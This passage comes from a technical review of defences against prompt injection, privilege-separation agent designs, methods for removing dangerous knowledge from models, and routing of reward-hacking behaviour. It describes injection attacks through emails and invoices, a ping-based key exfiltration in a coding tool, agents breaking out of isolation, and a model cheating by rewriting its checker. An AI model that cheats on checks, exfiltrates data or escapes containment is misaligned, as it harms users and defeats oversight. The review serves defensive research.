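Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against attacking language models trained by trial and error to defeat a particular target. They compared the gates with SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model on similar examples. The table gives the success rate of the strongest attacker in each case.

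| Model | No added defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

These are large improvements over fine-tuning, and the data can't explain them because both defences learned from the same examples. But the gates don't guarantee protection. An attack that used GPT-OSS-20B's weights still reached a 50% success rate against them, though it needed about three times as much computation as it did without the gates.

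The gates only slightly lowered scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. On agent benchmarks, Llama completed 58.5% of tasks on one, up from 53.7%, but only 18.3% on another, down from 33.7%. GPT-OSS-20B warned users about an injection in 3.1% of cases, down from 11.0%. A minority of its heads had learned to attend more to untrusted text, and with only those heads' gates on, the model gave a warning in 28.2% of cases. The model seems to need to attend closely to an injection to report it.

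The gates act directly in every layer, whereas ASIDE changes only the input embeddings. The gates are still only a structural aid, because training decides how far each one closes and the formula never lets a gate reach exactly zero.

### Resisting a command by dropping the text

A model can avoid obeying a sentence by treating it as data or by skipping it. Most security tests count both as successes, but a model that skips every sentence resembling a command is not very useful for translation.

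*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,168 cases that distinguishes whether a model obeys inserted text, processes it as data or ignores it. In one case, the model is asked to list all the universities in a text where someone has inserted the question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers "California" has obeyed the insertion. One that adds Stanford to its list has processed the question as data, and one that lists only the other universities has ignored it.

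The results for Llama 3.1 8B show how differently defences can work. The rows don't add up to 100%, because an answer can both obey and process the insertion, or do none of the three.

| Version | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| ISE | 14.0% | 20.3% | 53.6% |
| ASIDE | 5.7% | 24.7% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |

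ASIDE made this model much less likely to obey the insertion, but less likely to process it properly. SecAlign improved both figures, although it too made the model skip more text. None of the 48 combinations of models, defences and settings that Hermon and colleagues tested achieved both high security and high fidelity, their term for not skipping text. The model with the highest fidelity, 96.5%, obeyed more than half of the insertions.

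Further training can reduce the loss. Hermon and colleagues trained the SecAlign model to prefer processing an insertion over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On editing tasks, which the training had not included, the model then processed 80.6% of insertions, up from 43.2%, and still obeyed fewer than 1%. The tradeoff is therefore not fixed, at least for insertions like these. The test insertions didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

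Some sentences will remain ambiguous, and the right treatment depends on what a mistake would cost. If dropping a harmless sentence costs F and obeying a malicious one costs S, a system that must either keep a sentence or drop it should drop it when the probability that it is malicious exceeds

F ÷ (F + S).

For an agent that makes payments, F might be $1 and S $99, so it should drop anything with more than a 1% chance of being malicious. For a translator, F might equal S, and the threshold would be 50%.

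### Could a hard mask leave a model useful?

A hard mask would give untrusted text exactly zero attention, as the causal mask does for later tokens. The causal mask already provides some protection, because an email that comes after an agent's instructions can't change the model's internal representation of those instructions. But the email can still affect the model's answer, which comes after both and draws on both.

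If a mask stopped the answer from drawing on the email, both directly and through indirect routes such as a later user message that had drawn on it, the email could not inject anything, whatever the model's weights. But the model also couldn't summarise the email. Attention passes on lists of numbers, and nothing in them marks one part as information and another as a command. Pant and colleagues exempt hard masks from their theorem, but in their proof they describe a model that pays no attention to untrusted text as functionally useless.

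*Origin Is All You Need* (Zhang, Huang and Gu, 2026) comes close to a hard mask. Its model subtracts a large number, which training can adjust, from the attention score whenever the answer or the user's text would attend to untrusted text. With this penalty, attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded 0.7% of the time on one test and almost never on three others, and two attacks that used the model's weights succeeded less than 2% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues switched the penalty off, the success rates on the first four tests rose to between 68% and 90%, so the protection came from the penalty rather than the rest of the training.

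However, the penalty suppresses everything labelled untrusted, including legitimate content. In the training data and the matching test, only the injected words had that label, while the document around them counted as trusted. Real software can detect that an email came from a stranger, but not which sentence in it is malicious. If it could identify that sentence, it could delete it. The general test of usefulness also contained no untrusted documents, so the good results don't show that the model can work with untrusted text.

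Shilov and colleagues provide better evidence of how much a hard mask would hurt a model's performance. They reduced GPT-OSS-20B's attention to untrusted text by the same factor in every head, without any training, and measured how many agent tasks the model completed while under attack.

| Weight of untrusted text relative to trusted text | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 60.8% | 11.1% |
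| 9% | 50.8% | 1.5% |
| 4% | 22.6% | Under 0.4% |
| Learned gates, different in each head | 59.6% | 1.1% |

On a second benchmark, the strongest reduction left the model completing only 2.7% of tasks. A full mask would presumably do worse on any task that depends on the untrusted text. Training might help the model perform tasks under a partial reduction, as the learned gates show, but it can't restore information that a full mask blocks.

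Separate encoders could avoid this problem for some tasks. One network would read the email and pass only a limited type of answer, such as a date or a yes or no, to a second network that controls the tools. An attacker could still supply a false date, but couldn't use it to instruct the second network to forward someone's messages. This would be enough for an agent that needs to know when a meeting starts, but not for one that translates letters, because a translation has to keep everything in the letter, including any commands.

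## Can privilege separation be enforced around the model?

Developers can enforce privilege separation without a model that reliably tells instructions from data. An agent can use two ordinary models, one with access to tools and one that reads untrusted text, with conventional software between them. That software can guarantee that the untrusted text never reaches the model with the tools. This protection reduces the number of tasks the agent completes, in one design by nearly half, and most of these designs protect only against outsiders.

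### A planner that never reads the email

The software developer Simon Willison proposed the two-model pattern in 2023. A planner receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. This is privilege separation as in OpenSSH, with the planner acting as the monitor.

When a tool returns untrusted text, the surrounding program stores the text under a name, called a variable, and shows the planner only the name. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how the work proceeds:

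1. The planner calls the email tool. The program stores the emails as `emails` and tells the planner that name.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise `emails`. The program stores the answer as `summary`.
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with `summary` as the text. The program fills in the real summary and sends it.

If an email contains a command to forward the whole mailbox, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no way to forward anything. It can still write a bad summary, and a hidden instruction could make it return an empty one. The separation is enforced from outside the model. In CaMeL, a well-known system of this type, the planner writes its plan as code.

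### An address from a hostile email

The two-model pattern protects the choice of tools but not the data passed to them. Suppose Ana asks her agent to send the quarterly report to the address in Ben's latest email. The planner never reads the email. It has the quarantined model extract the address, then passes it to the email tool as a variable. If an attacker wrote that email in Ben's name, the agent follows Ana's request and sends the report to the attacker.

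A line such as "Please use my new address" is enough, so the email doesn't need to contain a command. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with payments, where an attacker puts a false account number on an invoice. If the user asks the agent to save the invoice details on Monday and pay the invoice on Tuesday, the agent uses the stored number and sends the money to the wrong account a day after it fetched the document.

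### Answers too short to hold a command

The pattern also prevents the planner from making decisions that depend on the text. For example, an agent can't fix a bug described in a public report if its planner never learns what the bug is. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) lets the quarantined model answer the planner, but only with numbers, true-or-false values or items from a list the developer wrote in advance. As the quarantined model writes, the program blocks any token that would break the required form.

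For example, a manager might ask an agent to count the open bug reports that describe a crash and to alert an engineer if there are more than ten. One of the 40 open reports contains hidden text telling the agent to email out the customer database. The quarantined model reads the reports and returns a count. Whatever the hidden text does to that model, the planner receives only a number from 0 to 40, which can't instruct it to email anything.

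A choice among k items carries at most log2(k) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A count from 0 to 40 has 41 possible values, so it carries at most 5.4 bits. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent chooses from 52 types of bug, so its choice carries at most 5.7 bits. A short sentence takes several hundred bits in ordinary text storage. The limit disappears if numbers can be any length, since a 100-digit number carries 332 bits, enough to encode about 41 characters. A planner is unlikely to decode such a number and obey it, but an upper limit on the number removes the possibility with almost no drawback.

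A short answer can still be false. If the quarantined model reads all 40 reports together, one hostile report can change the count from 12 to 0, and nobody alerts the engineer. It is safer for the model to read each report separately and answer true or false, while ordinary code adds up the answers. Each hostile report can then change the count by at most one. The developer also has to choose the list of allowed answers carefully, because an attacker may be able to make the model pick any of them.

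Jacob and colleagues built three agents with and without this protection and planted a command in text that each had to read.

| Agent | What the planner learns from the untrusted text | Tasks completed without protection | Tasks completed with protection | Attack success rate without protection | Attack success rate with protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores from 0 to 10 for each review | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
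| Calendar | Meeting times from a fixed list | 90% | 91% | 63% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | Type of bug, file numbers, line numbers and similar details | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The tests used only one planted command per agent, but the zeros don't depend on its wording, because no command can get through as text. The shopping agent's result is more limited, because its planner still reads the rest of the product page directly, and on a real marketplace the seller writes much of that page. False reviews have limited effect, because the planner receives the median score, which one dishonest reviewer can seldom move far.

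The bug-fixing agent completed a third fewer tasks with this method. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to bug reports relying on ordinary language, which a list of line numbers can't replace. They also had to do considerable testing to decide what the planner should receive. The method therefore suits tasks where a few numbers or choices contain most of what matters, such as finding a meeting time.

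### Labels that follow the data

Restricting the form of answers doesn't solve the problem of Ben's address, because the planner never needs to see it. The agent is a confused deputy. Information-flow control addresses this by attaching labels to data, carrying them through every step and checking them before each tool call. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built an agent called FIDES that works this way. Microsoft (2026) has since added it as an experimental feature to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

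FIDES labels each piece of data for trust and secrecy. Data is either trusted or untrusted, and anything made from a mixture is untrusted. The secrecy label can list the people who may read the data. Only people who may read all the sources of a piece of data may read the result. For example, if Ana, Ben and Cleo may read one document and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a summary of both.

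By default, a model's answer gets the combined label of everything the model has read, because it is hard to tell which parts influenced it. Once the planner reads one untrusted email, all its later decisions count as untrusted. To avoid this, FIDES puts a result in a variable when reading it would make the planner's label stricter, and shows the planner everything else.

Before a tool runs, the software can check two rules:

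- **Trust:** an action with consequences, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the planner chose it on the basis of trusted data. The developer can require the same of particular inputs, such as the recipient of a message.
- **Secrecy:** data may go out only if everyone who will receive it is allowed to read it.

Ana's request would then proceed as follows.

| Step | Trust | Who may read the result |
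|---|---|---|
| The planner reads Ana's request | Trusted | Anyone |
| The planner fetches the report, stored as `report` | Trusted | Ana and Ben |
| The planner fetches the email, stored as `email` | Untrusted | Ana and Ben |
| The quarantined model extracts an address, stored as `address` | Untrusted | Ana and Ben |
| The planner tries to send `report` to `address` | Blocked | Blocked |

The call breaks the trust rule because the recipient comes from untrusted data. It also breaks the secrecy rule because the attacker's address belongs to neither Ana nor Ben. If Ana had typed Ben's address herself, the software would have allowed the call. But it would also block the call if the email were genuine and Ben had a new address, since the labels would be the same.

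FIDES can make exceptions for short answers. If a user wants the agent to check an email and add any proposed meeting to the calendar, the planner can receive only a yes or no on whether the email proposes one. That answer is untrusted, but a developer may decide that a single bit is harmless and let the planner act on it. The quarantined model then extracts the date and time into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar tool.

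The labels track data that the agent copies or processes, but not what an observer could infer from the agent's actions. If an agent writes to a supplier only when a secret sales figure is below target, the supplier learns something about the figure just by receiving a message. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading a secret.

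### What the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts, with attacks hidden in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. No attack succeeded when the software enforced the rules. In tests without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of the banking tasks. Adding labels and rules cut this to 37.5%, and FIDES, which also hides data in variables, completed 52.5%.

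Part of this loss is unavoidable because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trust rule is meant to prevent. The scores also include some luck. One task was to change the user's password if there was a suspicious transaction. The planner couldn't see the transaction's subject line, but it judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which counted as a success.

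Other losses come from poor planning. The planner in FIDES isn't given the rules, so it may open an email it doesn't need and then have its next action blocked. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the planner the labels and rules. Prudentia also instructs the planner to explain, before opening a variable, why it needs the contents and what it will do next. The planner can also ask the user to endorse a document as trusted, so if an email contains ten jobs, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals.

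Kolluri and colleagues compared four GPT-5 agents on AgentDojo. A person had to approve every consequential action by the ordinary agent, but only rule-breaking actions by the other three.

| Agent | Tasks completed without human help | Tasks completed with unlimited human help | Human interventions in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52 |
| Labels and rules only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40 |
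| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7 |

An ordinary agent that acted without asking anyone would presumably also complete about 72.3% of the tasks, so by that comparison Prudentia did not reduce task completion. But the planner has to be good enough to use the extra information. With GPT-4o, Prudentia completed 42.5% of tasks without help, fewer than FIDES's 50.3%. It also used more computation. An average banking task with GPT-4o cost 3.9 cents, compared with 1.5 cents for FIDES and 0.4 cents for labels and rules alone.

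Endorsement is a weak point because a user who endorses a hostile email lets the planner read it as trusted text. The completion rates come from tests without attacks, so they don't measure how often real users would make that mistake.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) focuses on what happens after a system blocks an agent's call. In a basic system, labels only become stricter, so an agent that has read one untrusted page may be unable to finish its work. When the paper's system, also called APPA, blocks a call, it gives the agent a list of permitted ways to continue. The agent might have to complete a missing step, get approval for that exact call, or have a trusted program remove the sensitive parts of the data.

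The agent can also start a temporary copy of itself to read the untrusted page. The copy can return a form whose fields the original agent specified beforehand, such as a ticket number and a severity level, with limits on every number. The program then discards the copy's conversation, so the original never reads the page. The values may still be false, and the developer has to decide whether to treat them as trusted.

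Across two benchmarks and three models, APPA completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 runs. If the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.2%, but they repeated 44 task designs and so were not fully independent. Task completion depended heavily on APPA's recovery features. On a set of corporate tasks, the agent using GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% with all of APPA's features, 56.5% without temporary copies and 35.0% without the lists of remedies. APPA did much better on these tasks than two versions of FIDES, but Kravchenko and colleagues configured those versions themselves and left out several rules that the tasks tested, so the comparison is weak evidence about FIDES in general.

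SPA, the system by Girrens and Wang, uses labels in agents that keep results from one request to the next. Before any tool runs, the planner writes a complete plan in a small language that lets software check every step, branch and loop in advance. Saved results keep their labels, and later planners see only a description of each result. In the invoice example, the account number would still be labeled untrusted on Tuesday, so the software would reject the payment.

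| Test | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks | Attack success rate without checks | Attack success rate with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| AgentDojo tasks split into several requests | 62.5% | 35.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

SPA's label checks reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half and stopped very few attacks, but the attacks mostly tried to insert commands, which a plan fixed in advance already prevents from changing what the agent does. The checks are more useful against false data, such as the account number, and Girrens and Wang acknowledge that their tests only weakly covered attacks that are stored and take effect later. SPA is also unusually strict. A single untrusted input is enough to block a tool that requires trusted data, and the planner cannot revise a rejected plan. The results for Prudentia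 and APPA suggest that better planning and a way to recover could restore many of the lost tasks.

Labels spread further when several agents work together. Suppose a payroll agent sends a salary total to a reporting agent through a coordinator. The coordinator has now handled confidential data, so the software may block its next email to a customer, even if the email has nothing to do with salaries. A direct link between the payroll and reporting agents would avoid this.

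*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this effect for different arrangements of agents and measured the share of tool calls that introduced confidential data or ran after an agent had received some. The share was lower in arrangements with more direct links (a correlation of −0.96 across nine arrangements). Using more agents also lowered it, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them.

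But more links mean more channels to monitor. Connecting every pair among n agents takes n(n − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five agents and 190 for twenty. Even the best arrangement did not stop labels from spreading, so a practical system also needs a safe way to relax them. The simulation contained no language models and did not measure completed tasks, so it is better evidence of which arrangements help than of how many tasks they would save.

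### A planner with bad aims

Costa et al. and Kolluri et al. assume that the planner can be trusted, and Girrens and Wang leave alignment failures out of scope. Trusting the planner is reasonable for a defence against outsiders, but it leaves out the possibility that training has given the planner harmful aims.

The trust rule gives no protection against such a planner, because the label records only where data came from, not what the planner intends to do with it. If the planner has read only Ana's request, its decisions count as trusted, including a decision to delete her files. The secrecy rule would still stop it from sending the report to a stranger, if the software always enforced that rule. But some policies allow data out whenever the decision to send it is trusted. Costa and colleagues explain that such releases "can be assumed to be intentional", which would be dangerous if the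 planner had aims of its own. OpenSSH's monitor was ordinary code that people could audit, but the planner is a language model whose good behaviour depends on training.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and other organisations, argues that developers should treat the planner as untrusted too. Software should block prohibited actions whether they result from an attack, a mistake or a misaligned aim. APPA follows this approach by letting its model propose any call but not create an approval for it. This is a better starting point for alignment because the guarantee no longer depends on the planner's aims, but it covers only actions that someone has thought to prohibit.

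Developers can easily overlook a way for data to leave the system. Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown servers, but it allowed `ping`, which checks whether a server responds. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how an instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and send them out in the address lookup that `ping` performs. Agents can also attack the software that enforces the rules on them. In 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal test got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

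Even without such gaps, least privilege only limits the damage. If an agent can pay at most ten invoices a day, each for up to $500, a planner with bad aims can misdirect no more than $5,000 a day. A company can decide whether it could afford that loss. The maximum damage is much harder to calculate for an agent that writes software, because the permission it needs to fix bugs also lets it add them deliberately.

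## Can dangerous knowledge be confined to removable parts?

Software around an agent can take away its tools, but a model that only answers questions can still explain how to grow a dangerous virus. Applying least privilege to knowledge would mean giving each user a model with only the abilities that user needs. A developer could train one model, keep its virology in a separate part, and remove that part for everyone except vetted researchers. AI researchers have built small models that work roughly this way, and have moved some of the knowledge in larger models that were already trained into removable parts. Deleting such a part always removes what it holds, but some of the knowledge usually remains in the rest of the model.

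### Why knowledge spreads, and why unlearning comes undone

Ordinary training doesn't confine knowledge to particular parts of a model. When a model is trained on a paper about viruses, nearly all its weights change a little, including ones that also help with grammar or chemistry. Afterwards, no set of weights contains only the virology, or at least nobody knows how to find one.

Unlearning methods aim to remove dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning the finished model. RMU, a widely used method, trains the model so that dangerous text pushes the internal values at one layer towards a fixed random direction, while ordinary text produces nearly the same values as before. The model then does badly on questions about the dangerous subject.

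Fine-tuning can bring the knowledge back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) traces this to how most methods change the strongest patterns in the model's internal numbers, which further training easily restores, but barely change the weaker ones. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the knowledge eventually returns with every method. After ten passes through the attacker's data, a score for recovered knowledge was 0.999 for RMU and 0.752 for the most resistant of three methods.

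Researchers disagree about what kind of data is enough to restore the removed knowledge. In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), a small number of related examples restored it completely, but unrelated examples did not. Other experiments restored most of it with 250 million tokens of general instructions, from which the researchers had removed the life-science portions. The difference in quantity may explain the conflict, and a collection that large probably still contained some biology.

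Fine-tuning undid the unlearning from every method tested in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), but a developer who keeps control of the weights can repeat the unlearning afterwards with little compute. Unlearning is therefore least useful for models anyone can download.

### Leaving the data out

Data filtering removes dangerous text before training starts, so the model never learns from it. Researchers treat it as the standard for other methods to match. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Wikipedia, removed biology in different ways, and measured how much fine-tuning each model needed to match an unfiltered model on biology. After unlearning with RMU, a model needed 13 million tokens of biology text. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million, or 92 million if the filter had also removed medicine, chemistry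 and environmental science. Even filtering, then, only delays an attacker who has the weights and enough biology text.

Filtering also needs good labels. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that caught 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data, more than half of it harmless. With filtering, a developer who wants to offer five versions of a model with different knowledge must train five models, which is far too expensive for the largest models.

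### Choosing which weights learn from which text

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping the dangerous text in the training data but controlling where the model stores what it learns from it. For each example, a training program calculates a gradient, which determines how each weight changes. Gradient routing multiplies each weight's gradient by a number that depends on the example's label. Multiplying by 1 leaves the update unchanged, and multiplying by 0 cancels it. If a virology paper would raise one shared weight by 0.003 and one weight in the virology part by 0.002, routing can cancel the first change and keep the second. The model still uses both weights to process the paper.

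The developer adds new weights to the model, trains the model with routing, and then deletes those weights. A little fine-tuning on harmless text repairs any damage from the deletion.

Anyone with labels good enough for routing could use them to filter the data instead. When labels are missing, routing has an advantage because of an effect called absorption: once part of a model specialises in a subject, it seems to take in related material that wasn't routed there. Cloud and colleagues confined what a model learned from predicting the word "California" to a single position in its internal lists of numbers. After training, that position was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", though they hadn't routed those words.

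Shilov and colleagues measured how much dangerous knowledge ends up outside the removable weights. In their version, selective gradient masking, text labelled as dangerous updates only the removable weights. The method switches those weights off for some of the harmless text so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Unlabelled text updates all the weights as usual. They trained a model on English and Spanish stories, treating Spanish as the dangerous subject and leaving a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked. If they had only filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all 144 million unlabelled tokens.

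Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, all tiny by current standards. Spanish is much easier to tell from English than dangerous biology is from harmless biology. In the Wikipedia test, where the labels came from a real classifier, a model with its biology weights deleted needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, as many as after the strictest filtering. The method slowed training on general knowledge by 5 to 6%.

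### GRAM: several models from one training run

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends routing to several subjects at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start from an ordinary transformer, in which every layer has a block that processes each token's numbers separately after attention. They keep this block as the core and add a small module beside it for each sensitive subject, usually a tenth of its size. The layer's output is

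h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the list of numbers entering the layer, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. A researcher with permission to use the virology module gets a model with that module's switch set to 1, and everyone else gets a model with the switch set to 0.

Training proceeds in batches, groups of examples that the model learns from together. The label on a batch determines which parts process it and which weights change. These are the settings for the more realistic experiments:

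| Batch | Active parts | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| General text | The core, plus one random module in 20% of batches | Those of all active parts |
| Text labelled as virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module's every time, the shared weights half the time |
| Unlabelled text | The core and every module | All |

The separation is deliberately incomplete. Half of the virology batches also change the shared weights (second row), because this makes the model better overall. Roland and colleagues varied this proportion in a small model trained on children's stories. Removal was most thorough when labelled text never changed the shared weights, but general performance was also weakest.

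They report performance as a compute ratio. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token, and it falls during training. To score a GRAM model on a subject, they find the point at which an ordinary model, trained on everything, had the same loss on that subject:

compute ratio = steps the ordinary model needed to reach the GRAM model's loss ÷ steps it needed to reach its own final loss.

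Suppose the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps. With its virology module off, the GRAM model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary model did after 6,000 steps, so its compute ratio is 0.60. A ratio of 1 would mean that turning the module off had removed no virology knowledge.

A ratio of 0.60 doesn't mean the model has 60% of the virology knowledge. Much of what helps to predict a virology paper is ordinary English, which the model is supposed to keep. Loss also falls slowly late in training. If it were proportional to the number of steps to the power of −0.1, a model with a ratio of 0.60 would have a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's. The ratio also doesn't measure how much less the model could help someone grow a virus.

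The children's-story experiment gives the fullest comparison. Four of the 48 story topics, including alien encounters, stood in for sensitive subjects. The last column shows the ratio after fine-tuning on a small sample of the removed topics.

| Method | General topics | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
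| Unlearning (a method called MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM comes very close to filtering in every column, while fine-tuning almost completely reverses the unlearning.

Roland and colleagues then trained a model with 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM again roughly matched filtering. A single GRAM training run produced five versions of the model, one with general knowledge only and four with one subject added, while filtering took a separate run for each. The modules also worked together, so four of them could provide 16 combinations.

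The similarity to filtering held for models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, and both methods removed knowledge more thoroughly in larger models. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues trained each of the two largest sizes only once, and a change in training procedure at 5 billion weights made the retained virology better than they had intended.

A simpler method, training a model on general text only and then fine-tuning a small add-on for each subject, did about as well in these tests. GRAM was better at combining subjects, and much better when labels were missing. With labels on only half of the data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and the add-ons, which had to treat unlabelled virology as general text. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, 0.96 compared with 0.99.

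A real classifier will tend to miss particular kinds of documents, such as papers that describe a dangerous technique in unusual terms, rather than a random half. A module specialised in typical virology may not absorb those papers. The 0.60 result is good evidence that GRAM tolerates incomplete labels, but weaker evidence that it tolerates systematically wrong ones.

Roland and colleagues also note that some abilities, such as making vaccines and making biological weapons, may overlap too much for any method to separate. They have not tested GRAM at the scale of the leading models, where its complexity might also deter developers. They do not know whether the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and refuse requests, would strengthen or weaken the separation. Their simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens per subject, and they expect an attacker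 with more to recover more.

### REX: moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM has to be built into a model from the start of training. REX (Relocating into Removable Experts) works on finished models, but only those of a type called mixture of experts. Each layer of such a model contains many small blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, has 256 experts per layer, and its router picks eight for each token.

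Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, describe the method in three stages:

1. In each layer, find the eight experts that dangerous text uses most compared with general text. Add copies of them to the model and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Dangerous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones, while the router learns from both. General text can't use the new experts, because the program sets their scores to minus infinity, as a causal mask does for later tokens. The old experts gradually lose dangerous knowledge that they no longer practise.
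3. Delete the new experts, then use RMU to clean up what remains.

The third stage, the clean-up, contributes more to removing the knowledge than the method's name suggests. Qwen3.5 originally scored 83.2% on a multiple-choice test of potentially hazardous biology knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. Deleting the new experts lowered the score only to 62.9%, and the clean-up then lowered it to 32.4%. The same clean-up without any relocation or deletion lowered it to 41.6%. Putting the new experts back into the cleaned model raised its score to 80.8%, so they did contain the knowledge.

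REX's main advantage appears after further training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned each version on the 250 million tokens of general instructions mentioned earlier. Of the nine rival methods, RMU had the best score before fine-tuning without severely damaging the model.

| Version of Qwen3.5 | Biology score before fine-tuning | Biology score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% |
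| RMU, the best rival | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| REX, new experts present during fine-tuning and deleted afterwards | 32.4% | 42.8% |
| REX, new experts deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% | 63.0% |

The main result, a rise from 32.4% to 42.8%, applies only when the new experts are in place during fine-tuning. These experts absorb most of the biology knowledge that returns, and the developer then deletes them. This protects a company that finishes training its own model before releasing it. Someone who downloads the released model doesn't have those experts, so the last row shows the result that matters in that case. If a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 42.8% means it knows about 24% of the answers, and 63.0% means about 51%. Jin and colleagues did not test fine-tuning on biology texts, which someone who wanted the knowledge back would choose over general instructions.

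REX also removed some harmless knowledge. Qwen3.5's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, while RMU left it unchanged. Across the three models in the study, biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the loss, so REX evidently removed some medical knowledge along with the dangerous biology.

### Routing bad behaviour

Reward-based training can teach a model to cheat, for example by changing a test so that its program passes. Developers can penalise cheating that a monitor detects, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents GRAFT, a method that adds two sets of new weights to a finished model. Attempts that the monitor flags can change only one set, while all other attempts change both.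 After training, the developer deletes the set that the flagged attempts changed. The monitor does not affect the reward, so evading it brings no extra reward.

In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on puzzles in which it had to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model wrote both the solution and the program that checked it, so it could cheat by changing the checker. A monitor caught only checkers that accepted any answer. When training penalized those checkers, the model stopped writing them, but in about 26% of attempts it removed the rule against reusing numbers. A model trained with GRAFT cheated in up to 38% of attempts before one of its two sets of weights was deleted and in 1.6% afterward, compared with 4.7% before any of this training. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than it had before training. When both sets of weights learned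 from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after one set was deleted.

Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on recordings of programming tasks, half of which contained cheating. They labelled only a fifth of the cheating. When prompted to cheat, the finished model cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained on perfectly filtered recordings cheated on about 30%. Without such a prompt, most methods led to little cheating, and GRAFT had no clear advantage. The researchers did one training run per method in this experiment.

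These results don't show that behaviour separates as cleanly as knowledge. In the puzzles, the model never started cheating in ways the monitor would have missed, probably because the obvious kind of cheating already earned full reward, so deletion had only that kind to remove. But in some small tests with a 135-million-weight model, undetected cheating kept appearing during training and largely disappeared when the weights were deleted. However, Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, because flagged and unflagged behaviour did not clearly update different weights.

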